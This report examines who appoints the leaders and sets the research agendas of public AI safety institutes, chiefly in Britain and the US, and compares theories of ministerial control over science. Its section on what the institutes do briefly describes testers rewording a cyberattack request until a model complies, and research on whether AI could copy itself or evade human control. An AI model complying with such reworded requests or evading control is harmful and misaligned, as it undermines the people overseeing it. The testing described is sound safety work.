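# Who appoints the leaders and sets the research agenda of public AI safety institutes

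## What a public AI safety institute is and who can steer it

A public AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems or researches their risks. Britain and the United States each founded one in 2023, and other governments followed. In most of these institutes, ministers or officials choose the director and the priorities. Ministerial control is the power of elected or politically appointed officials to choose an institute's leader, priorities or publications. Much of older science instead uses academic self-governance, in which researchers or boards of researchers choose the leaders and judge which research goes ahead. AI safety institutes are few and young, and nobody has yet measured how either arrangement affects them, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from other public bodies and other sciences.

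Most of the recent record concerns two institutes, one British and one American. UK AISI opened as the AI Safety Institute, and the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported in *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name the Associated Press used in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Under all three names it has been the same small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce.

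### What the institutes do

Their most distinctive work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines an AI model before its developer releases it. The developer gives the institute's staff early access, and the staff try to make the model misbehave. They might ask for help with a cyberattack, which the model should refuse, then reword the request until it complies and record which wording worked. The developer can then fix the fault before release. Developers publish some of the results. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model, lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Anthropic's equivalent document for its Mythos and Fable models does the same.

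Besides testing, the AI Security Institute says it studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether they could copy themselves or evade human control, and how they might influence people's views. It also gives grants to outside researchers and releases its testing software for anyone to use.

The case for creating these institutes was that the companies building the most capable AI systems know far more about them than any ministry does, and that a government must be able to recognise a danger before it can act on it. UK AISI says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The American institute originally had a similar task, which was to lead national work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models.

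Most institutes test by voluntary agreement with developers and have no power to compel access. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where American officials crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Those officials can also buy the cars they test, but nobody can buy a model that its developer has not released. Transformer reported that no law obliges AI companies or other federal agencies to heed the US centre, and UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. Such institutes depend on ministers, who control their money and leadership, and on developers, who can be slower to share the next model if they dislike an institute's findings. Independence from ministers would not remove the dependence on developers.

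### Two budgets

Press comparisons usually put the US centre's funding at about $10 million a year and UK AISI's at about £66 million, as Mint did in September 2026. Official figures support both numbers, with some adjustment.

The statement Congress attached to its 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, assigns the American centre "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the centre's base as $11 million. Transformer estimates about $15 million for the year by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund.

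The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that housed UK AISI, listed £66 million for the institute in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). The often quoted £66 million is therefore correct only for the year that ended in March 2026. At the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, these amounts are about $88 million and $80 million. Britain thus spends eight or nine times the American appropriation, or nearly six times if the loan counts. This is why the Associated Press described the US budget as an eighth of the British one, while Transformer called the British budget almost six times the American.

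Both numbers may soon be out of date. NIST has asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer put its total staff at more than three times the US centre's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the US centre struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in private companies. An institute may do weak or narrow work simply because it is small, so it is risky to attribute any difference between the two institutes to how their governments control them.

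### Five levers of control

A government can steer an institute by appointing and dismissing its leader, setting its agenda and budget, approving its publications, and moving or renaming it.

Dismissal is the fastest way to steer an institute. In April 2026 the White House removed a new head of the US centre four days into the job. The threat of dismissal also works, because a director whom a minister can dismiss at will has good reason to guess what the minister wants.

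Agenda-setting means deciding which questions an institute studies, not how it studies them or what it concludes. In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave the US centre five focus areas, including the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. UK AISI's published list emphasises misuse, safeguards and loss of control. Neither list determines what the institute will find, but an institute can carry out every study honestly and still not examine a question that a minister would rather avoid.

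Funding decisions often shape an institute's agenda. In its 2027 budget request, NIST divided the proposed increase for the centre into $11 million for rapid tests of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The same request would cut NIST's quantum research by 32% and its biotechnology work by 35%. Congress makes the final decision, so the officials who direct an institute's work do not always control its budget.

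Publication is the last stage of an institute's work that a government can control. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, though testing continued. Officials can still read unpublished results, but outside scientists cannot check them and the public cannot use them to judge the company or the government.

Renaming an institute may signal a major change or very little change. American officials said that dropping "safety" from the centre's name reflected a new focus on innovation and standards. When Britain renamed its institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work "won't change", DIGIT reported. Moving an institute usually matters more, because its director then answers to someone with different aims. Some members of Congress have discussed taking the US centre out of the Commerce Department,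 partly because the department's main mission, economic growth, can conflict with a safety body's priorities.

An institute can be free of government control in one respect and subject to it in another, so comparing the independence of two institutes requires specifying which power is meant. Suppose a panel of scientists appoints an institute's director for six years, and no minister can dismiss her or tell her what to test, but the law requires a minister's signature on every report. She finds that a new model from the country's largest software company will help an amateur break into hospital records. The minister, who has just welcomed the company's investment, doesn't sign the report until months after the model's release. In a neighbouring country, the minister can dismiss the director at any time, but the institute must by law publish every result within thirty days. The same finding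 would be published there, but the director might be dismissed for it, or might foresee that and never run the test.

### From ministry unit to academy

DSIT funds all the bodies in its spending plan, but they differ in who makes the decisions. Together they cover nearly the whole range of possible arrangements.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the closest to ministers. In mid-2026 it described itself as a directorate of DSIT, so its chain of management ends with a minister. The US centre has one more layer, NIST, between it and the commerce secretary.

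An arm's-length body is a public body outside a ministry's line management, with its own board or legal personality. One British example is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and has a planned budget of £220 million for 2026/27. Governments can also move such bodies into a ministry. The plan scheduled the UK Space Agency to merge into DSIT in April 2026.

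Research councils distribute public money to scientists who work elsewhere, mostly based on peer review, in which other specialists in the field assess proposals or results. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings the British councils together, expects £38.6 billion over four years. Under the Haldane principle, a British convention now partly written into law, researchers rather than ministers choose individual projects, but ministers still influence how the money is divided between broad areas. DSIT has set curiosity-driven research, government and social goals, and support for innovative companies as its three priorities, and UKRI has said it will align its budget with them.

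Ministers have the least control over universities and national academies, which choose their own leaders and whose researchers largely choose their own questions. Their budgets are much less independent of government. Britain's academies, for example, expect £910 million from DSIT over the same four years.

Distance from government also has a disadvantage. UK AISI presents its place in government as an advantage because it brings backing from the prime minister's office and ties to the national security agencies. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. A university laboratory could publish more freely but find it harder to get a minister, or perhaps a developer, to act on its findings.

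### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is protection from political direction through written rules, such as a fixed term for the director or limits on dismissal. Actual independence is how far an institute chooses, carries out and publishes its work without political direction. Anyone can establish formal independence by reading the rules, but to establish actual independence they need to know what happened inside the institute, often from people who have reasons to keep quiet.

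The US centre's formal status may not show who steers it. The Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but reported in the same article that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously. If their account is right, statutes and organisation charts would not have shown the change. Its consequences are uncertain. Critics fear altered or muted findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The centre's duties had no basis in statute in mid-2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

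A body with weak formal protection may also have considerable freedom. UK AISI has sat inside DSIT, a ministry that wants AI companies to prosper. DSIT's press release on the institute's new name quoted Anthropic's chief executive on how the company's model might improve public services, and on the company's continuing work with the institute, which tests its models. UK AISI has still gone on finding faults in those models. This is only limited evidence of its freedom, because ministers may leave an institute alone either because they respect its judgement or because its staff have learned to avoid trouble. Outsiders can't tell which until a finding embarrasses the government.

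### Judging the research

Research quality means the soundness, usefulness and originality of results. Each available measure covers part of this, and a government's decisions can distort several of the measures.

The simplest way to judge an institute's work is to count its reports. In its budget request, NIST proposes to judge the extra spending on the US centre by the number of testing reports it publishes on frontier models: eight in 2027, rising to twelve by 2029, compared with four rising to five without the new money. A careless report adds as much to this total as a careful one, and a ban on publication would reduce the total to zero even if the quality of the testing had not changed.

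Citations in later papers measure a work's influence on other researchers. They build up slowly, run higher in large fields than in small ones, and exclude confidential findings, which is a serious gap for an institute that examines unreleased products. Expert ratings measure soundness more directly. UK AISI's study of how conversational AI persuades people, for example, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Science*. But reviewers can share the blind spots of their field, and they may not have access to the model used in the study.

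The institutes can also be judged by whether anyone used their results. UK AISI is well ahead on this measure, since the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that Transformer examined list several vulnerabilities from the British institute and none from the American one. But the British institute has far more staff to look for faults, and the companies decide which findings to publish, so an American discovery could have reached a developer privately and never been made public.

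A larger weakness of all these measures is that they score only the studies an institute carried out. If a minister steers researchers away from an important danger, the remaining papers may be as sound and as widely cited as before. A minister may also do some good by pushing researchers towards a neglected problem, but citation counts can take years to reflect it, if they ever do.

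## The written rules on appointment, dismissal and research agenda

By the summer of 2026 neither Parliament nor Congress had passed a law establishing its country's AI safety institute. Ministers created both bodies by announcement and could change them the same way. In July 2026 the British prime minister broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK Government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, covers the institute in half a sentence.

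The table compares the rules at six institutes and has an extra row for a bill that would give the US centre its own statute. A dash marks a point left open.

| Institute | Legal footing and host | Who appoints the leader | Term and dismissal | Who sets the agenda | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No statute; part of the Cabinet Office | Government, on a selection panel's recommendation | Three years expected but not binding; on dismissal, no published rule found | Chief research officer leads on science, inside a ministry | No published rule found |
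| US centre | No statute; part of NIST | No published rule found | No published rule found | Commerce secretary | No published rule found |
| US centre under the House bill | Statute, lapsing after five years | Commerce secretary, through an under secretary | Neither in the bill | Duties listed in the bill, with discretion for the director | Director, except for developers' information |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act; part of a Commission department | European Commission | General EU staff rules | AI Act and the department's annual plan | — |
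| Japan | Part of a public corporation | — | — | Council of ministries | — |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act; part of a state-funded laboratory | — | — | Tasks listed in the act | — |
| India | Network under the electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission | — | — | IndiaAI Mission | — |

UK AISI's director and chief research officer are equals who jointly run an organisation of about 200 people, according to the institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. The director leads on policy, national security and operations, while the chief research officer leads on scientific direction. This partly separates the choice of research questions from the person who deals most with ministers. But both work inside a government department, and no published rule prevents a minister from overruling them.

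The officials above them have had mixed duties. Before the July move, one director general at DSIT was responsible for both the institute and "AI opportunities", according to the UK Government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, so the same department promotes the use of AI and employs the people who look for its dangers.

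The US centre's closest equivalent to a charter is a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the centre's change of name in June 2025. In it, Lutnick said the centre would make voluntary testing agreements with developers, compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in the rivals' systems, and help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Officials could use the word "demonstrable" to exclude a danger that researchers suspect but have not yet shown. Lutnick did not specify who would appoint the centre's director, how long the director would serve, or who could remove them.

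The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act, passed later that year, gave it a role in supervising the most capable general-purpose models. Unlike the British and American institutes, it therefore helps enforce a law. It is still part of the Commission's digital policy department, and the Commission chooses both its head and the lead scientific adviser who guides its technical work.

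The act gives more protection to a separate scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and they must publish their interests. If they suspect that a model poses a specific risk at European level, they can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The office may then open an assessment but does not have to.

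Japan, South Korea and India attached their institutes to existing public bodies. Japan's, founded in February 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation whose head the economy minister appoints. South Korea's opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and under the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science minister may operate such an institute. India announced a network of universities and other research partners in January 2025. A host organisation can protect an institute from a minister's short-term wishes, but it also has its own interests. The Korean host, for example, develops AI technology and might not welcome a finding that such technology is unsafe.

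### How Britain recruits the institute's staff

The strongest written protection for UK AISI's leadership comes from a general civil service law, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which requires departments to select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets this in its *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) to mean that departments must advertise a job publicly, judge every candidate by the same published criteria, and offer the post to whoever a selection panel ranks first.

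A minister with an interest in the appointment agrees the job description and the make-up of the panel, and may meet each shortlisted candidate if a representative of the Commission attends. The minister may not sit on the panel, or add or remove candidates. A minister who dislikes the result can ask the panel to reconsider, but if the panel then changes its ranking of the candidates, the Commission's board must approve the change before anyone is appointed. For external competitions at director level, a commissioner normally chairs the panel.

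The rules let a minister decide what sort of person the institute needs, but make it hard to appoint a friend. For example, a minister who wants a director from the intelligence services rather than a university can make national security experience an essential requirement, which will discourage most academics from applying. But if an academic applies anyway and the panel ranks her first, the minister can't simply appoint the runner-up.

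These rules also cover only appointment. UK AISI's advertisement asked candidates to agree to stay for at least three years, but stated that this was not binding on either side. Civil servants serve the government of the day, so a minister who had no say in the final choice of director can still redirect the director's work as soon as the job begins.

UK AISI has filled many of its specialist posts outside these rules. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The 2010 act allows the Commission to except appointments from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the method the two bodies worked out, which they called a "class approval". The Commission approves a type of job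 before the institute knows whom it will hire, and sets conditions on how the institute must choose. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute regularly reports whom it has hired. The Commission began with a few posts, expanded the pilot as it gained confidence in the reporting, and has since offered the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen such appointments at the institute, which departments reported between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is the director level of the senior civil service, but the list also covers people paid as much as a director, which is why it includes software engineers. It also includes the heads of testing and of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend.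 All fifteen were temporary appointments of 24 months. Every other entry on the list was a secondment, a temporary move from another employer.

A department can employ someone by exception for up to two years without asking the Commission again. Such appointments help with recruitment but may weaken independence. A head of testing with eight months left on a contract may hesitate to press an unwelcome result on the managers who will decide whether to seek an extension. There is no evidence that this has happened at UK AISI, and a researcher who could earn several times as much at an AI company may care less than most people about renewal.

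Exceptions also make patronage possible. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, public interest in several appointments elsewhere in the civil service led the Commission to review how departments used exceptions in 2024. It looked at July and August of that year, found fewer exceptions than usual, and was largely satisfied with how departments approved them, but made six recommendations, including that departments challenge requests more robustly and keep better track of them. When it asked again in December 2025, only about half of the organisations had fully carried out the recommendations. The conditions attached to each class approval and the publication of senior names are sensible safeguards for UK AISI, though both depend on the Commission's continued attention.

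### The House bill on the American centre

Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the bill to put the US centre into law, has argued that it would be unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would give its director much less protection.

The mid-June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the commerce secretary, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST, to appoint a suitably experienced director within three months. The draft sets no fixed term, places no limits on dismissal, and gives neither Congress nor any body of scientists a role in the choice.

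The director would gain some freedom in other respects. She could evaluate any AI system she considered relevant, and could send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the commerce secretary. She would also decide whether to publish an evaluation, which would be a considerable change because the administration had reportedly halted publication that same month. But the secretary could presumably still replace a director who published more than the secretary wanted.

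The centre would also need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had given it. The draft leaves open whether this requirement would cover the results of the centre's own tests on a model that a developer had lent it. If it did, the director's freedom to publish would apply mainly to models already on sale.

On 25 June 2026 the House committee on science replaced the draft with a version that it described as making "conforming and technical changes", and sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to 0, according to the committee. Members also added to the research agenda work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research. Obernolte withdrew two amendments, one to raise the centre's funding and another to lift the June draft's cap of fifteen on the number of technical experts it could hire. He told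 the committee that both numbers needed more work before the bill reached the floor, Roll Call reported.

A month later the bill had still not gone beyond the committee, FedScoop reported. Two other proposals would give the centre a basis in law. Senators from both parties introduced one in February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The other is part of a nearly 270-page draft that would also stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Combining the two measures could delay the centre's legal basis, since lawmakers who want the testing may oppose the limits on states.

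### Scoring the rules

Political scientists have tried to quantify the protection that rules like these give against political control. The best-known attempt is Fabrizio Gilardi's index in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), adapted from a measure of central bank independence. Gilardi scores each rule from 0 (no protection from politicians) to 1 (full protection). He averages the scores within five groups (the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers), then averages the five results.

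Four of the items on the agency's head concern term, appointment, dismissal and renewal.

- Term of office: more than eight years scores 1, six to eight years 0.8, five years 0.6, and four years 0.4. A shorter term, or one whose length the appointer decides, scores 0.2, and no fixed term scores 0.
- Appointment: the agency's own board scores 1, a mixture of executive and legislature 0.75, the legislature alone 0.5, the government collectively 0.25, and one or two ministers 0.
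- Dismissal: a head whom nobody can dismiss scores 1. Dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, silence in the rules 0.33, and dismissal at the appointer's discretion 0.
- Renewal: a term that cannot be renewed scores 1, one renewable once 0.5, and one renewable repeatedly 0. A head who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

The next table applies these four items to the two institutes and to two older science funders, UKRI and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's university research. The calculation is this report's own, and it leaves out Gilardi's other two items on the agency's head, which cover whether the head may hold another government post and whether the law requires independence.

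| Body | Term | Appointment | Dismissal | Renewal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 |
| US centre | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 |
| UKRI | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 |
| NSF | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

The president appoints the NSF's director for a six-year term with the Senate's consent, but may remove the director early. The NSF scores 0.8 for the term and 0.75 for the appointment, and dividing the sum by four gives 0.39. At UKRI the responsible minister appoints the chief executive and decides the length of the term. UKRI scores 0.67 for dismissal because the legal grounds for removal, such as unfitness, are treated as unrelated to policy. Since the minister judges who is unfit, a stricter scorer might give 0, which would reduce UKRI's average to 0.05.

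Neither AI institute's leader has a fixed term to renew, which scores 0 in the table. The institutes earn points only because their written rules don't mention dismissal. For the American centre, those points overstate the leader's protection, because the White House removed one head after four days. The House bill would leave the centre's score at 0.08, since it adds neither a fixed term nor a limit on dismissal.

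UK AISI and the US centre have identical scores even though their leaders are appointed differently. Gilardi's scale has no category for appointment by a civil service panel under an outside regulator, so the table puts UK AISI in the nearest one, appointment by a minister. A scorer who treated the panel like an independent board would give UK AISI 1 for appointment, raising its average from 0.08 to 0.33, almost the same as the NSF's. The agency-head items also don't cover who chooses the research questions and who approves publication, perhaps the two most important powers at an institute that produces only information.

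Averaging also gives credit for rules that other rules undercut. The NSF scores 0.8 for its director's six-year term, even though the term is worth little when the president can end it at any time. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop addressed part of this problem in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012). They treated independence as a trait that can't be observed directly and used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each rule indicates it. This improves on equal weights, but it still measures only what the rules provide.

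### Whether written rules bind

Researchers have disagreed about how closely formal independence predicts actual independence. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis to study sixteen Western European regulators, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how fully it counted as formally independent and as independent in practice. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, since some agencies scored higher in practice than on their formal rules and others scored lower. An agency's age, its links with similar agencies abroad, and the number of political actors who could block a change in the law also helped explain how independent it was in practice.

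Hanretty and Koop, by contrast, found in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. They used the departures of agency heads as a sign of political interference. The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Rules on terms and dismissal directly affect when a head leaves, so a study of departures is likely to detect their effect. Maggetti's measure covered more of an agency's work, where informal pressure can have more influence. Both studies concern regulators, most of which can issue binding decisions. An AI safety institute that relies on the goodwill of ministers and developers may have fewer other ways to protect its independence when its rules fail.

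The recent history of the National Science Board shows how quickly such rules can fail. The board approves the National Science Foundation's major awards and guides its policy. It normally has 25 members, whom the president appoints for six years. About a third of the terms end every two years, so a president who serves four years would normally replace about two-thirds of the board and have to work with the rest.

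In 2025 the board's members kept their seats, but at least one thought they had lost much of their influence. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, resigned in May. She wrote in *Time* that NSF staff had told the board that a cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, could reject grants that expert reviewers had already assessed. The administration also rescinded thousands of approved grants and asked Congress to cut the foundation's $9 billion budget by more than half, but Congress refused.

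On 24 April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board by email. The email told each member that their position was "terminated, effective immediately" and thanked them for their service, as the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026) reported. The board was due to meet the following week and was finishing a report on the state of American science, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026).

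The White House justified the dismissals by citing *U.S. v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court case that it said raised doubts about whether officials not confirmed by the Senate may use the powers Congress gave the board. NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) quotes Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, who saw "a puzzling disconnect" between this argument and the dismissals. If the board's powers were unconstitutional, removing its members would not fix that. The White House also said that it wanted to work with Congress to update the law and that the foundation's work continued without interruption.

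The law had given the members six-year terms without limiting the president's power to dismiss them. American courts have generally held that a fixed term limits how long an official may serve but does not prevent earlier dismissal. In *Severino v. Biden* (2023), for instance, a federal appeals court let the president remove a member of an advisory council before his term ended. The board's terms alone would score 0.8 on Gilardi's scale, even though they gave the members no protection from dismissal. One member, the biologist Roger Beachy, feared that a new board would take orders from the administration, but stressed that it was too early to know.

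Keivan Stassun, an astronomer who also lost his seat, thought deep cuts would now be easier to make. But Congress still controlled the money and had some control over who ran the foundation. The NSF's director had resigned in April 2025, before his six-year term ended, and in March 2026 the president nominated James O'Neill, an investor and former health official, to replace him. In November the Republican chairman of the Senate's health committee, Bill Cassidy, declined to hold a vote. FedScoop's *Senate panel drops vote on Trump's pick to head National Science Foundation* reported that his reasons included doubts about the "independent judgement" O'Neill would bring to the job.

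The requirement for Senate consent held because senators could enforce it and had their own reasons to do so. Nobody outside the White House could enforce the board members' terms in the same way. British recruitment rules can be enforced similarly to the Senate requirement, since the Civil Service Commission can refuse to approve a changed result.

Such a veto can block an appointment without producing an independent leader. By November 2026 the NSF had been without a permanent director for nineteen months. Its chief of staff, Brian Stone, a 26-year veteran of the agency, was doing the job and planned to leave at the end of the year. If the Senate had not confirmed a director by then, the agency's leaders expected to work "closely with the White House" to find the next stand-in, according to a staff memo quoted in FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee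 vote*.

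## The arguments for and against ministerial control of science

Ministers' power over AI safety institutes is a fault only if someone else should have that power. People were arguing about who should direct public science long before AI. Supporters of ministerial control rarely wanted ministers to dictate results, and supporters of self-governance usually accepted that a parliament decides how much to spend. They disagreed mostly about other decisions, such as who leads a research body and which problems it takes on.

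### Public money and public purposes

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, made the best-known American case for political control in a series of bills he introduced from 1942. He reasoned that because taxpayers pay for public research, whoever spends their money should answer to somebody they can vote out. He therefore wanted the president to appoint the head of any national science agency. He also wanted the government to own the patents on work it paid for, and to spread research money across the states instead of leaving most of it to a few rich universities.

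The plan to spread the money also shows a risk of political control, because a senator with a say over research grants has a reason to send them to his home state even if the best laboratory is elsewhere. Kilgore's side could answer that voters accept the same risk with roads and military bases, and that a board of professors can favour its own universities just as easily. But elections are a weak check on a small science body, since hardly anyone will choose a president for how he runs a centre that costs about $10 million a year.

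The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher worked out what it would mean for research to serve the public in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He called science "well-ordered" if it pursues the questions that representative citizens would choose after a proper discussion. The citizens start with their own preferences. Experts tell them what each line of research might achieve, and the citizens hear about one another's needs, which may change what they want. They then agree on priorities and on which methods are morally unacceptable.

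Suppose such a group had to set an AI safety institute's agenda. One member wants to test whether chatbots are rude to children, but after a biologist explains how a model might help someone grow a dangerous virus, she puts that risk first. The biologist then hears from a man whose disability benefit was stopped by faulty software, and moves that problem up his list.

No country chooses its research this way, and Kitcher meant the procedure as a standard for judging real institutions. He rejected what he called "vulgar democracy", in which research follows whatever voters want before they have learned anything about it. His argument therefore supports neither a minister who takes priorities from opinion polls or lobbyists nor a board of computer scientists who have never asked anyone else what they fear from AI.

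Another argument for control is urgency. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a communist, thought science could relieve hunger and disease much faster if somebody planned it. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), he argued that innovation, especially the use of innovations, was collapsing under capitalism, and he called for socialism and the planning of science, as the historian David Edgerton relates in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*.

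The Second World War gave advocates of planned science their best evidence. Britain had no radar in 1935. Nearly all night bombers still got through in 1940, but by 1944 radar-controlled guns had made a second Blitz of that kind impossible. Britain's early atomic bomb project, run under a minister's authority, also advanced quickly. But wartime projects had an agreed goal and an obvious test of success. Edgerton also stresses that neither radar nor the bomb was a British invention. Government direction sped up the development of ideas already in circulation. Henry Tizard, who chaired key committees on both projects, thought war on the whole slowed the advance of knowledge.

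Bernal's supporters can fairly reply that many public problems need exactly this kind of development. But the reply covers only problems that somebody has already recognised, because a government cannot plan for a danger it has never heard of.

In *Saving Science* (2016), Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued that researchers who answer only to one another come to serve their own careers and produce many papers that are unreliable or that nobody uses. He wanted them to answer to people who need the results. His examples include the US Defense Department, which needed technology that worked, and a breast cancer research programme in which patients' advocates help judge proposals.

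However, a user can be a bad judge of research if its findings are unwelcome. An army that buys a faulty radio soon finds out and wants to know why, but a minister who has promised that AI will bring growth may prefer not to learn that a popular model is unsafe. Sarewitz's argument works best when the people judging the research are those who will suffer if it is wrong. For an AI institute, these might be hospitals, banks and the staff who defend government networks, and a minister is a poor substitute for them.

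### What officials cannot know

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic argument against directing science. He imagines a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each helper a share of the pieces to work on alone would achieve little, because few of the pieces in any share would fit together. The best method is to let the helpers work in sight of one another, so that each can see what the last piece has made possible and add the next. If a manager directed every move, the group could do only what that one person could think of.

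Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate their work by reading one another's published results and choosing their next problems accordingly. He compared this with a market, in which buyers and sellers adjust to prices that nobody sets. In his view, no official could replace the process, because the knowledge it uses is scattered among thousands of specialists.

Polanyi argued that specialists can judge one another's work, even though each understands only a small part of science, because each can also judge neighbouring fields. A physicist can assess some chemistry and a chemist some biology, and chains of such overlaps keep standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine.

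He also thought that the benefits of research were too unpredictable to plan for. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If two well-informed people couldn't foresee the use of a forty-year-old theory, Einstein couldn't have chosen his problem with that use in mind.

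The example also helps Polanyi's opponents, because governments planned the atomic bomb, at great expense and for a definite purpose, even though nobody had planned relativity. Polanyi accepted that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he deliberately left the large amount of work done in government and industrial laboratories out of his argument. His claim that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill" therefore concerns basic research, even where he doesn't say so.

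Polanyi's main evidence was an episode he took part in. In 1945 a government grants committee asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, for lists of neglected subjects that universities should develop. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry, which he found vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent universities a letter recommending seven new schools of research, but the letter had almost no effect. Polanyi concluded that no central authority could improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But scientists had drawn up the lists and had no money to carry them out, so the episode is weak evidence about what a minister with a definite aim and a budget could do.

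Polanyi admitted that self-governing scientists will sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, because they must reject most implausible ideas to keep cranks from swamping the journals. He thought the risk worth taking because the profession also gives its highest honours to people who overturn accepted views. Quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance, and thirty years after that Max Planck, who proposed it, was almost as highly regarded as Newton. An eleven-year wait is short for physics, but it would be far too long for a warning about an AI model due for release within a month.

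### Unwelcome findings and new governments

People who distrust ministers' motives can argue that a minister has an interest in what research finds, whether or not ministers know less than scientists. If a minister controls publication, a study showing that the minister's own policy has failed may never appear, and the public won't know there is anything to object to.

A ministry can withhold scientific information without anyone lying. Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE, or mad cow disease, reported in 2000 that officials at Britain's agriculture ministry had restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987. The ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. Phillips accepted that the government believed the risk to people was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist reaction. That belief was wrong, and outside scientists would have had a better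 chance of correcting it if they had known more sooner.

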